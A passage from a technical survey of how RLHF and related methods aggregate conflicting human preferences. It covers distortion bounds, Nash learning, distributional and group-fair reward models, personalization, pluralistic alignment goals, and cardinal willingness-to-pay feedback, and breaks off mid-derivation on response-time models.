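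Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data resemble the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues took up this question in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which keeps scores within a fixed range, and attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the model in the example writes C once in a million responses, $B$ is about 14. If no response is more than five times as common in one distribution as in the other, $B$ is about 1.6.

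When the distributions match, the exponential loss disappears, and RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. That factor matters at realistic values of $\beta$, because doubling a distortion of 2.5 would cut the guaranteed share of welfare from 40% to 20%. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss under mismatch relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

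Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train. This conflicts with deliberately varying the candidates, which reveals differences of value that don't show up in a model's own samples. The conflict seems manageable, because making a rare kind of answer four or five times as common adds much less to $B$ than filling the dataset with answers the model would never write.

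### Cycles, lotteries and Nash learning

A reward model ranks all responses in a single order, so it can't reproduce a cycle of majority preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Whichever response a developer ranks first, a majority of users prefer another one.

When majority preferences form a cycle, a maximal lottery chooses between responses at random, with probabilities set so that no other response or mixture of responses beats it on average. In this example it picks A 33% of the time, B 44% and C 22%. Against A, for instance, the lottery loses by 20 points when it picks B and wins by 40 points when it picks C, but it picks B twice as often, so the two cancel. When one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks that response, so a 40% minority facing a steady majority gets nothing rather than a share in proportion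 to its support.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to whole policies. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, without scoring each one separately. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the preferred response while staying near the reference policy. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, practical versions approach this equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy competes against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

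Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the lower bound exactly, for every population, reference policy and drift limit. Let $W$ be average utility, $\pi$ the equilibrium policy and $\pi^*$ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The steepest slope of the logistic curve limits how many votes $\pi$ can gain per unit of utility, and its flattening limits how few $\pi^*$ can gain, so

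$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(\pi) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,W(\pi^*)$$

At equilibrium the left side cannot be negative, because no permitted policy beats $\pi$. Rearranging gives an upper bound on $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi)$ that equals the lower bound. RLHF has no such guarantee in the example with C, because its scores depend mostly on comparisons with a response that the policy can't produce. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A.

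To do so, Nash learning needs an accurate win rate for A against B. If each makes up 0.1% of the candidates, only two of every million comparisons are between A and B. The guarantee assumes enough data to cover even these rare comparisons, and with limited data the possible error grows quickly as the rarest response gets rarer. Nash learning also can't recover information that the votes lack. In the case where 60% of users prefer A by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 1.0, it picks A, as RLHF does.

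### What more information about annotators can add

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't in general reveal which response has the higher average reward. This holds for any continuous model of choice, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another continuous model doesn't help. They then ask how much a developer could gain by knowing who gave which answers.

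A developer who can link even two answers from the same person can use such pairs to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then use the variance to correct DPO. This correction is approximate, because average welfare also depends on features of the population that the variance doesn't capture.

An exact method exists, but it needs much more information. Every type of user labels every comparison, and the developer keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are the product of the individual odds. This product depends on the sum of the utility gaps, which has the same sign as their average. For example, five users in the proportions of the opening example would include three who prefer A by 0.1 and two who prefer B by 1.0. With $\beta = 5$, they agree on B about 5% of the time and on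 A about once in 100,000, so the unanimous answers clearly favor B, but the developer discards the other 95% of the answers.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the policy directly. With more than three types of user, a loss of the form they study can find the best policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. A developer could avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but would have to train and store several models.

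The researchers tested the unanimous-answers method on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained in the usual way ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the order of average reward, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. They obtained the unanimous labels by redrawing the three users' choices for each pair until all three agreed. With real people, a developer would have to pay for every discarded round, so the gain of about four percentage points would cost more than the comparison suggests.

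The alternative is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are needed. They study rankings of language models, in which a user compares the same two models several times on one task, but the mathematics applies equally to rankings of responses.

Asking each user to compare the same two responses a second time may not help show which is better on average. In the population behind the lower bound, 20% of users prefer the special response by 1.0 and 80% prefer any other response to it by 0.1, so the special response is better on average. Reversing every preference gives a second population in which it is worse on average. Both populations split their votes evenly and change their answers equally often when asked twice. A third answer distinguishes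 them, because 24% of users in the original population pick the special response all three times and 19% pick the other one all three times, while these figures are reversed in the second population.

In general, $d$ answers per person are enough to estimate the averages of the first $d$ powers of the choice probability. The utility gap is the logarithm of the odds, which no finite combination of these powers can match exactly, but the error shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers per person must grow with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility the developer wants to detect, and that this many are enough. Estimating each person's gap and averaging the estimates can require a number that grows with $1/\Delta^2$.

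One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average. It collects a random number of answers from each person, usually few and occasionally many, and gives the rare long runs extra weight to make up for those it didn't collect. In simulations where $\Delta$ ranged from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. The number of different people still has to grow with $1/\Delta^2$, so detecting small differences takes many people.

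The method depends on independent answers, so memory is a particular problem. Someone who repeats an earlier choice to be consistent produces a long run of identical answers, which the formula counts as a strong preference. Aiyer and Shao also assume that $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone. If one person chooses more consistently than another only because she reads more carefully, the method will wrongly assign her stronger preferences. Asking people directly how strong their preferences are would avoid this inference but has its own problems.

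### Worst cases and the standard of average welfare

A distortion of 2.5 is for the worst possible population, and users of a real system may lose far less. Gölz and colleagues choose a realistic $\beta$ by supposing that a user would pick a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time. This gives $\beta \approx 4.6$ and a best possible guarantee of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. In simulations by Aouad and colleagues and by Shirali and colleagues, standard reward models ranked about nine pairs in ten correctly. These results also suggest moderate losses, but the researchers chose the simulated preferences.

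The ratio also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. In the population behind the lower bound, the best response is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave every choice unchanged, but the averages would become 0.70 and 0.58, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2. Comparisons cannot show whether a user's least favourite response is worthless or fairly good. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how satisfied a system's users will be.

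Rankings of real opinions can depend on which options people compare, which is one of the weaknesses the theory predicts. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 questions it could change the winner. The data come from survey questions rather than chatbot responses, and the estimates assume that people with the same political leaning have the same preferences.

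Aouad and colleagues support average welfare as the standard with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 and weighting everyone equally assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which people's choices cannot establish.

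Shirali and colleagues offer a more practical argument. Suppose one user's utilities are 4 for response A and 1 for response B, and another's are 0 and 2. A has the higher average, but B is better for whoever is worse off. Adding 10 to both of the second user's utilities changes none of her choices. A still has the higher average, by the same amount, but is now also better for whoever is worse off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank responses the same way for all utilities that fit the choices.

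That argument concerns what comparisons can support, not what is fair. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off could gather better information instead of settling for the average. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of standard a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz and colleagues treat high average welfare as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

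## Keeping several preferences instead of one

A single reward model combines annotators' conflicting preferences into one score per response before the policy starts to learn, even if the developer would rather serve both sides. Researchers have proposed instead keeping a distribution of scores, a reward for each group, a policy for each type of annotator, or a profile of each user. These methods need different data, and developers must still decide how the system should act on the differences it finds.

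### A spread of scores for each response

In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of hidden context, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The simpler version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. It treats a comparison as one independent draw from each response's distribution, with the higher draw winning. The loss when an annotator chose A over B is

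$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The wider the spreads, the closer the predicted vote is to 50%. A categorical version drops the bell shape and gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The researchers tested both versions on the unlabelled mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower value on the mixture correctly indicates that something outside the text affected the choices.

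They then ranked responses by the 1% quantile, the score that only 1% of draws fall below, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33s$. Suppose a refusal has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while a harmful but useful answer has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −2.0, compared with −0.2 for the refusal. This risk-averse ranking penalizes responses that score very differently on helpfulness and harmlessness.

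| Reward model trained on the mixture | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Scored the more helpful response higher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version failed roughly half as often as the standard model on jailbreak prompts, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. Both models that learned a distribution did worse than the standard one until the researchers ranked by the quantile. The figures describe only how the reward models rank responses, because the researchers did not go on to train a chatbot.

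Risk-aversion is less clearly a safeguard when annotators differ in their needs. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for most students and raises it by 20 for poorer ones. If leaving it out is worth zero to everyone, the 1% quantile of utility for mentioning it is −1, so the risk-averse choice is to leave it out. But we could equally say that poorer students lose 20 units when the chatbot omits the grant and get zero when it mentions it. Every student would still make the same choices, but the risk-averse choice would now be to mention the grant.

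As with a standard reward model, comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that they don't determine the scale either when scores are modelled as normal distributions, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no predicted vote. This rescaling doesn't change a ranking by quantile, but it does affect policy training, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight $\lambda$.

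Their remedy is to label each response separately as above or below a low bar and a high bar. With the bars at 0 and 1, a response that 69% of judgments place above the low bar and 31% place above the high bar has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. For a response with figures of 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is only 0.24. People are divided about the first response but agree that the second is middling.

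Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough to determine both numbers. They report that on four datasets with divided votes, their method predicted preferences and trained policies better than other methods. But the labels in these experiments came from existing reward models and AI judges, whose ratings the researchers reduced to one score per response. Such labels can set the scale, but they don't show whether people disagree about which responses are good enough.

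### Protecting the group that fares worst

A spread of scores doesn't show who dislikes a response. A developer who can sort annotators into groups could fit a separate reward to each group, then choose a policy that treats the groups fairly. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both responses average 2. Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, multiplies the two halves' utilities, so it favours the first response (2 × 2 = 4) over the second (3 × 1 = 3).

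MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, considers only the group that fares worst. It clusters annotators into groups, learns a reward $r_k$ for each group $k$, and trains the policy to maximise the smallest group reward. With the usual penalty for drift, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

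In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) minimize the largest regret of any group instead of maximizing the smallest reward. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared policy.

The two standards can lead to different choices. Suppose response A is worth 9 to the first group and 2 to the second, while B is worth 3 to both. Maximising the smallest reward selects B, which gives the first group six units less than A does and the second group one unit more. The largest regret is 1 under A and 6 under B, so minimising the largest regret selects A. If the policy can mix the two responses, it selects A six times in seven.

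Regret also has the technical advantage of depending only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't affect it but can change the MaxMin answer. However, regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards, so a group of careful annotators could count for more than a group of careless ones with equally strong preferences.

### Two populations with identical votes

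Methods based on groups need data in which the groups are visible. Consider two populations that rank the same three responses:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people rank them | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half rank them | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B against C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Favourite of the three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A 0%, B 50%, C 50% |

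If each person makes one comparison, the two datasets look the same however many people take part. A developer who wants a response that nobody ranks last should choose B in the first population and A in the second, but can't tell from the votes which population is the real one. Distributional preference learning can't help because it uses the same votes.

Asking each person to pick a favourite from all three responses distinguishes the two populations. So does linking two answers from the same person, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but C to B in the second.

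Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general form of this result for linear rewards, in which each person has a weight for every feature of a response. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every pairwise vote splits evenly, because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Choices among three responses can distinguish this divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose one half values the responses at 3, 0 and −3 and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. Under the three-option form of the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the middle response about 5% of the time, compared with 33% in an indifferent population.

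They then apply a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues that shows when single choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that extreme weights are rare enough, that the responses vary in every relevant direction, and that the responses shown to a person don't depend on that person's preferences. Annotators only need to name a favourite, not rank all three responses. Halpern and colleagues add that two comparisons per annotator also suffice under mild structural conditions, and that once developers know the distribution of types, they can optimise any measure of welfare, including egalitarian ones.

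With one answer per person, though, the theorem gives only the make-up of the population. Someone who picks A from three responses might belong to any type that sometimes picks A. A developer could use the result to train a fair shared policy, but would need more answers from a particular user to learn what that user wants.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a simulation to show how a good overall fit can hide this problem. Two simulated subgroups have opposite preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled votes learns weights close to zero. Its mean squared error is 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each subgroup. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the model is typically off by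 about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for each subgroup. The simulation was built to contain this conflict, so it doesn't show how often real users have such opposite preferences.

### Learning types without labels

Chidambaram and colleagues also adapt DPO to find types that nobody has labelled. Their method, EM-DPO, uses the standard statistical technique of expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which type and refitting the model for each type. The developer chooses the number of types and starts with one copy of the language model for each.

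In the first step, the algorithm computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k$ is the probability that its policy assigns to each of the annotator's choices. Suppose two types are equally common and an annotator has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second's gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.504 and 0.072, so the annotator belongs to the first type with probability 87.5%.

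In the second step, each copy of the model trains by DPO on everyone's data, with each annotator's choices weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$. This annotator's choices would count 87.5% towards the first policy and 12.5% towards the second. The algorithm updates the shares and repeats both steps. Another algorithm then combines the policies into one by minimising the largest regret.

The researchers used simulated annotators of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, to test the effect of a third option. Each annotator gave one answer. The table shows how often the policy that best matched each type ranked a test pair correctly.

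| Training | Type 1 | Type 2, its opposite | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choosing among three responses helped the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but not the third type. The paper describes this combination as the best on accuracy, which the third column contradicts. All the methods without labels fell well short of what was possible when the types were known, so even if the data can identify the types in principle, there may be too little of it to find them in practice. Part of the gain may also come simply from having more comparisons, since picking one response out of three records two wins instead of one.

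A second experiment used opinion poll data to simulate people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 simulated users in the training set answered 32 questions by choosing between two options. Compared with a single policy, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group, and from 75.4% to 76.7% for Pakistan. It lowered accuracy slightly for Indonesia and Mexico.

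The combined policy reduced the largest regret, the measure it was designed to minimize, from 3.18 to 1.73 in the poll experiment and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment. These results are promising for a fair shared policy, but the simulated annotators were designed to fall into distinct types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary along a continuum.

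### Adapting to one user

Personalization goes further and makes the reward depend on the individual user. For a linear reward, Chidambaram and colleagues show that varied comparisons from one person can determine that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A reward model with 1,000 features would need at least 1,000 comparisons from each user, while the median PRISM annotator made 19.

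Practical methods therefore rely on similarities between people. For example, Group Preference Optimization trains a model on the preferences of many groups so that it can infer a new group's preferences from a few examples supplied at the time of use. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), it avoids most of the overhead of keeping a separate model for each population.

A few answers are informative when there are few possible types of user. If two equally common types favour opposite sides, and each picks its usual side 75% of the time, three answers on one side make that side's type 27 times as likely as the other. The inference fails for someone who fits neither type. For example, a user who is religious and in favour of assisted dying may be assigned the preferences of whichever type her first few answers match.

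Tests with simulated users can miss this problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 synthetic people. A method could recover the preferences in these computer-written profiles but do worse with real people, who may combine their views less predictably.

### Three goals on one moral question

A developer who has found several preferences can respect them in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three goals. A system with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The term refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A system with steerable pluralism can faithfully answer from a requested viewpoint, and one with distributional pluralism gives each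 answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. In a survey of the chosen population, 70% said no, 20% said it depends on how the animals lived, and 10% said yes.

| Goal | What the system does | How to test it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three views and the reasons for each | Compare the reply with a list of reasonable answers | False balance |
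| Steerable | Gives a Jain or a utilitarian answer on request | Ask people who know the view whether the reply is faithful | Stereotyping |
| Distributional | Over 100 separate chats, says no about 70 times, "it depends" 20 times and yes 10 times | Compare the frequencies with the survey | Repeating popular but harmful opinions |

A system that matches a survey more closely can be worse at presenting the range of views. One that always says no, and so never mentions the other two views, would have to change 30% of its replies to match the survey, while one that gives each view a third of the time would have to change 37%. Even a system that matches the survey perfectly gives each user a single opinion, chosen at random, which is useful for simulating a poll but a strange way to advise someone about a moral question.

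Each goal also requires a choice that can't be made from the data alone. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. If the threshold were 15% agreement, the view that eating meat is wrong could qualify only on the strength of the arguments for it, because too few people hold it. Steering requires a list of permitted viewpoints, and matching requires a target population, which is hard to choose for a chatbot that people use worldwide.

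*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each goal needs its own evidence. If a system sounds more religious when a user asks for a Jain view, it has responded to the request but may have misrepresented Jain ethics. The survey in the distributional test only estimates what the population thinks, so a small mismatch may mean little.

The methods described above serve different goals. A set of policies for different types suits steering, and picking one at random in proportion to each type's share would approximate the population. A policy that minimises the largest regret produces one compromise, which may be fair but not show the range of opinion. Other researchers train for that range directly. Modular Pluralism combines a base model with models of particular communities and uses another model to merge their answers, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning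 for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives by itself.

Standard preference training probably works against the distributional goal. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that it makes models match populations less well. We would expect this from a policy that turns an answer's modest lead in votes into a near certainty of giving that answer.

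### Objections to keeping preferences apart

One worry is that the developer's choice of groups determines the result. Groups defined by nationality or gender hide large differences among their members. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this problem with broad categories and suggest considering attributes in combination, although this makes each group smaller. Methods that learn types avoid demographic labels, but the developer still chooses how many types to look for, and a minority can disappear into a larger type. As a partial remedy, the ICML position paper proposes that researchers disclose who is in each subgroup, how uncertain each subgroup's estimates are, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix.

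Small groups are also hard to measure. An approval rate based on 30 people has a standard error of about nine percentage points. If a developer measures 20 such groups that are equally satisfied, the lowest will appear about 17 points below the average by chance, and a method that protects the worst-off group will prioritize that one. Sharing most of a model's parameters between groups reduces the noise but makes small groups look more like the majority. Collecting more data from small groups avoids this problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends recruiting by quotas and releasing every annotator's answers. The HelpSteer2 preference dataset first published only averages but now includes individual answers.

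Personalization could also create echo chambers. If a user's record suggests that she sees nothing wrong with eating meat, a system optimized for her approval may leave out the arguments against it. A developer could personalize the tone, length and level of detail of an answer while requiring every reply on a contested question to cover the reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. But some users will like these answers less, so the developer would be overriding the preferences that personalization is meant to serve.

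Harm to third parties is a harder problem, because the people affected may not be among the annotators. A tenant might want a letter that falsely accuses the landlord of harassment. If every type of tenant prefers that letter, a policy can treat all the types fairly and still produce it, because the landlord's interests don't appear in the data. Sorensen and colleagues would allow customization only within limits that apply to everyone, and they accept that developers may have to rule out some viewpoints, such as those that promote hatred.

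Someone must then set those limits for people who disagree about them. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. An AI developer could likewise enforce a single rule and record the objections to it, so that the people who objected can reopen the question later.

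## How strongly someone prefers: what a pairwise choice leaves out

Even when an annotator never hesitates or contradicts herself, her pairwise choices don't record how strongly she prefers one response to another. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller in one response and misspells a word in a cover letter in another. The annotator compares each response with a corrected version and picks the correction both times. Both choices enter the dataset as wins of equal weight.

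Ignoring the strength of a preference does no harm if one model is better on every prompt, because counting wins will identify that model. Strength matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. It also matters when a system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre, an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025).

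### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons, which give only an order, can guarantee finding the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could produce, however many comparisons it uses. The theorem concerns the preferences of one person, the developer, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators.

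The proof uses only two models and two prompts, one about the dose of a medicine and one about the spelling of a word. Model M gives the correct dose but misspells the word, while model N spells the word correctly but gives a dangerous dose. One developer runs a health service, and another sells a writing tool whose users never ask about medicine.

| | Health service | Writing tool |
|---|---|---|
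| Value of the correct dose | 100 | 0.1 |
| Value of the correct spelling | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Choice on the dose prompt | Correct dose | Correct dose |
| Choice on the cover letter | Correct spelling | Correct spelling |
| Better model overall | M | N |

Both developers make the same choices, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm given identical data must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Picking a model at random doesn't solve the problem, because at least one developer would still get the wrong model half the time or more.

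Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in practice. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% had a higher loss than before training. Some of these increases may reflect ordinary errors on unfamiliar examples rather than being a result of improvements elsewhere.

### Why choice frequencies don't supply the strength

A defender of RLHF can reply that the theorem treats every choice as certain, while under the Bradley–Terry model choices are noisy, and how often one option is chosen over another shows how strongly it is preferred.

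Whitfill and Slocum answer that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone will choose a correctly spelled response over an otherwise identical one with an obvious misspelling, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over advice they can see is dangerous, so the fitted gaps will be about equal. Now suppose 99% of annotators choose the correct spelling but only 60% choose the correct dose, because many don't know what it is. The fitted gaps are ln(99/1), or about 4.6, for the spelling and ln(60/40), or about 0.4, for the dose. The misspelling would count more than 11 times as much as the wrong dose.

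Most preference datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often annotators would choose one response over the other. The reward model has to infer the gap between the two responses from similar pairs.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Cardinal feedback also gives the size of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum collect it by asking for willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. In this case it is the most that an annotator would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If that amount is $w$, the reward model minimises

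$$\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})-w\big)^2$$

Cardinal DPO trains the policy directly, replacing each reward with $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as ordinary DPO does. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted in this way to enough data, covering every prompt and pair of responses, always leads to the best available model. The proof assumes that people state their true values and that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1.

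Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgments by five annotators, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience. The response pairs come from Anthropic's public dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The annotators said informally that stating an amount made each item take 6–10% longer. In one high-value pair, which Whitfill and Slocum drew at random, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a low-value pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal.

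Cardinal DPO's learned rewards predicted the stated amounts on held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information. But the comparison favours cardinal DPO, because only cardinal DPO is trained to reduce this error. Suppose the amounts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Predicting zero for every pair gives a mean squared error of 1, while predictions with the same mean and variance but no relation to the amounts give an error of 2. A model could therefore halve its error by shrinking its predictions toward zero, without learning anything about the amounts. A correlation between predicted and stated amounts would be better evidence.

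A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model she preferred overall. DPO favours the model that wins on more of these prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total payment. Cardinal DPO picked a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which cardinal DPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. The overlap implies that annotators were indifferent in 12 of these trials, so both methods counted as right.

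Counting wins therefore worked about five times out of six, and payments corrected many of the remaining errors. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated preferences. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the simulated amounts were exact, which human answers never are. With the real CardinalPrefs data, the differences were smaller:

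| Test | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the pair as the annotator did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO gains on important differences and loses on style. But both methods rank pairs barely better than chance, and the results depend heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the figures in the first row become 50% and 65%, and at 0.25 both are 34%, which is worse than chance. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment.

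### What the payments assume

The annotators didn't actually pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which, they say, finds that stated and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration would be a problem only if annotators overstated some improvements more than others, since overstating every amount by the same factor would leave the trade-offs unchanged. An annotator might, for example, name a large sum for medical accuracy because a small one would seem callous. The annotators were also valuing answers to other people's questions, so someone who will never take the painkiller has to imagine what a correct dose is worth to the person who asked.

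Comparing amounts between people is hard for the same reason that adding up their welfare is, because a dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Part of the dataset also states values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. To put the amounts on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences due to wealth, but it can also remove real differences in importance. If one annotator's items include many serious errors, the division shrinks all of her amounts. No two annotators judged the same training item, so there is no way to tell from the data how often this happened. Agreement was about 67% on a small separate set of shared items. There were only five annotators, so one person's unusual idea of what matters could affect a large part of the dataset.

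### Response time as a measure of strength

Researchers can record how long annotators take to choose without asking them an extra question. Psychologists have found that people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, and often explain this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the total reaches a boundary.

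Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, put the boundaries at plus and minus one half. Let $g$ be the utility gap in favour of response A. The evidence starts at zero, drifts towards A at rate $g$ and also moves up and down at random, with a variance of one per unit of time. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +½ first and B if it reaches −½ first. The probability of choosing A is then $\sigma(g)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1,

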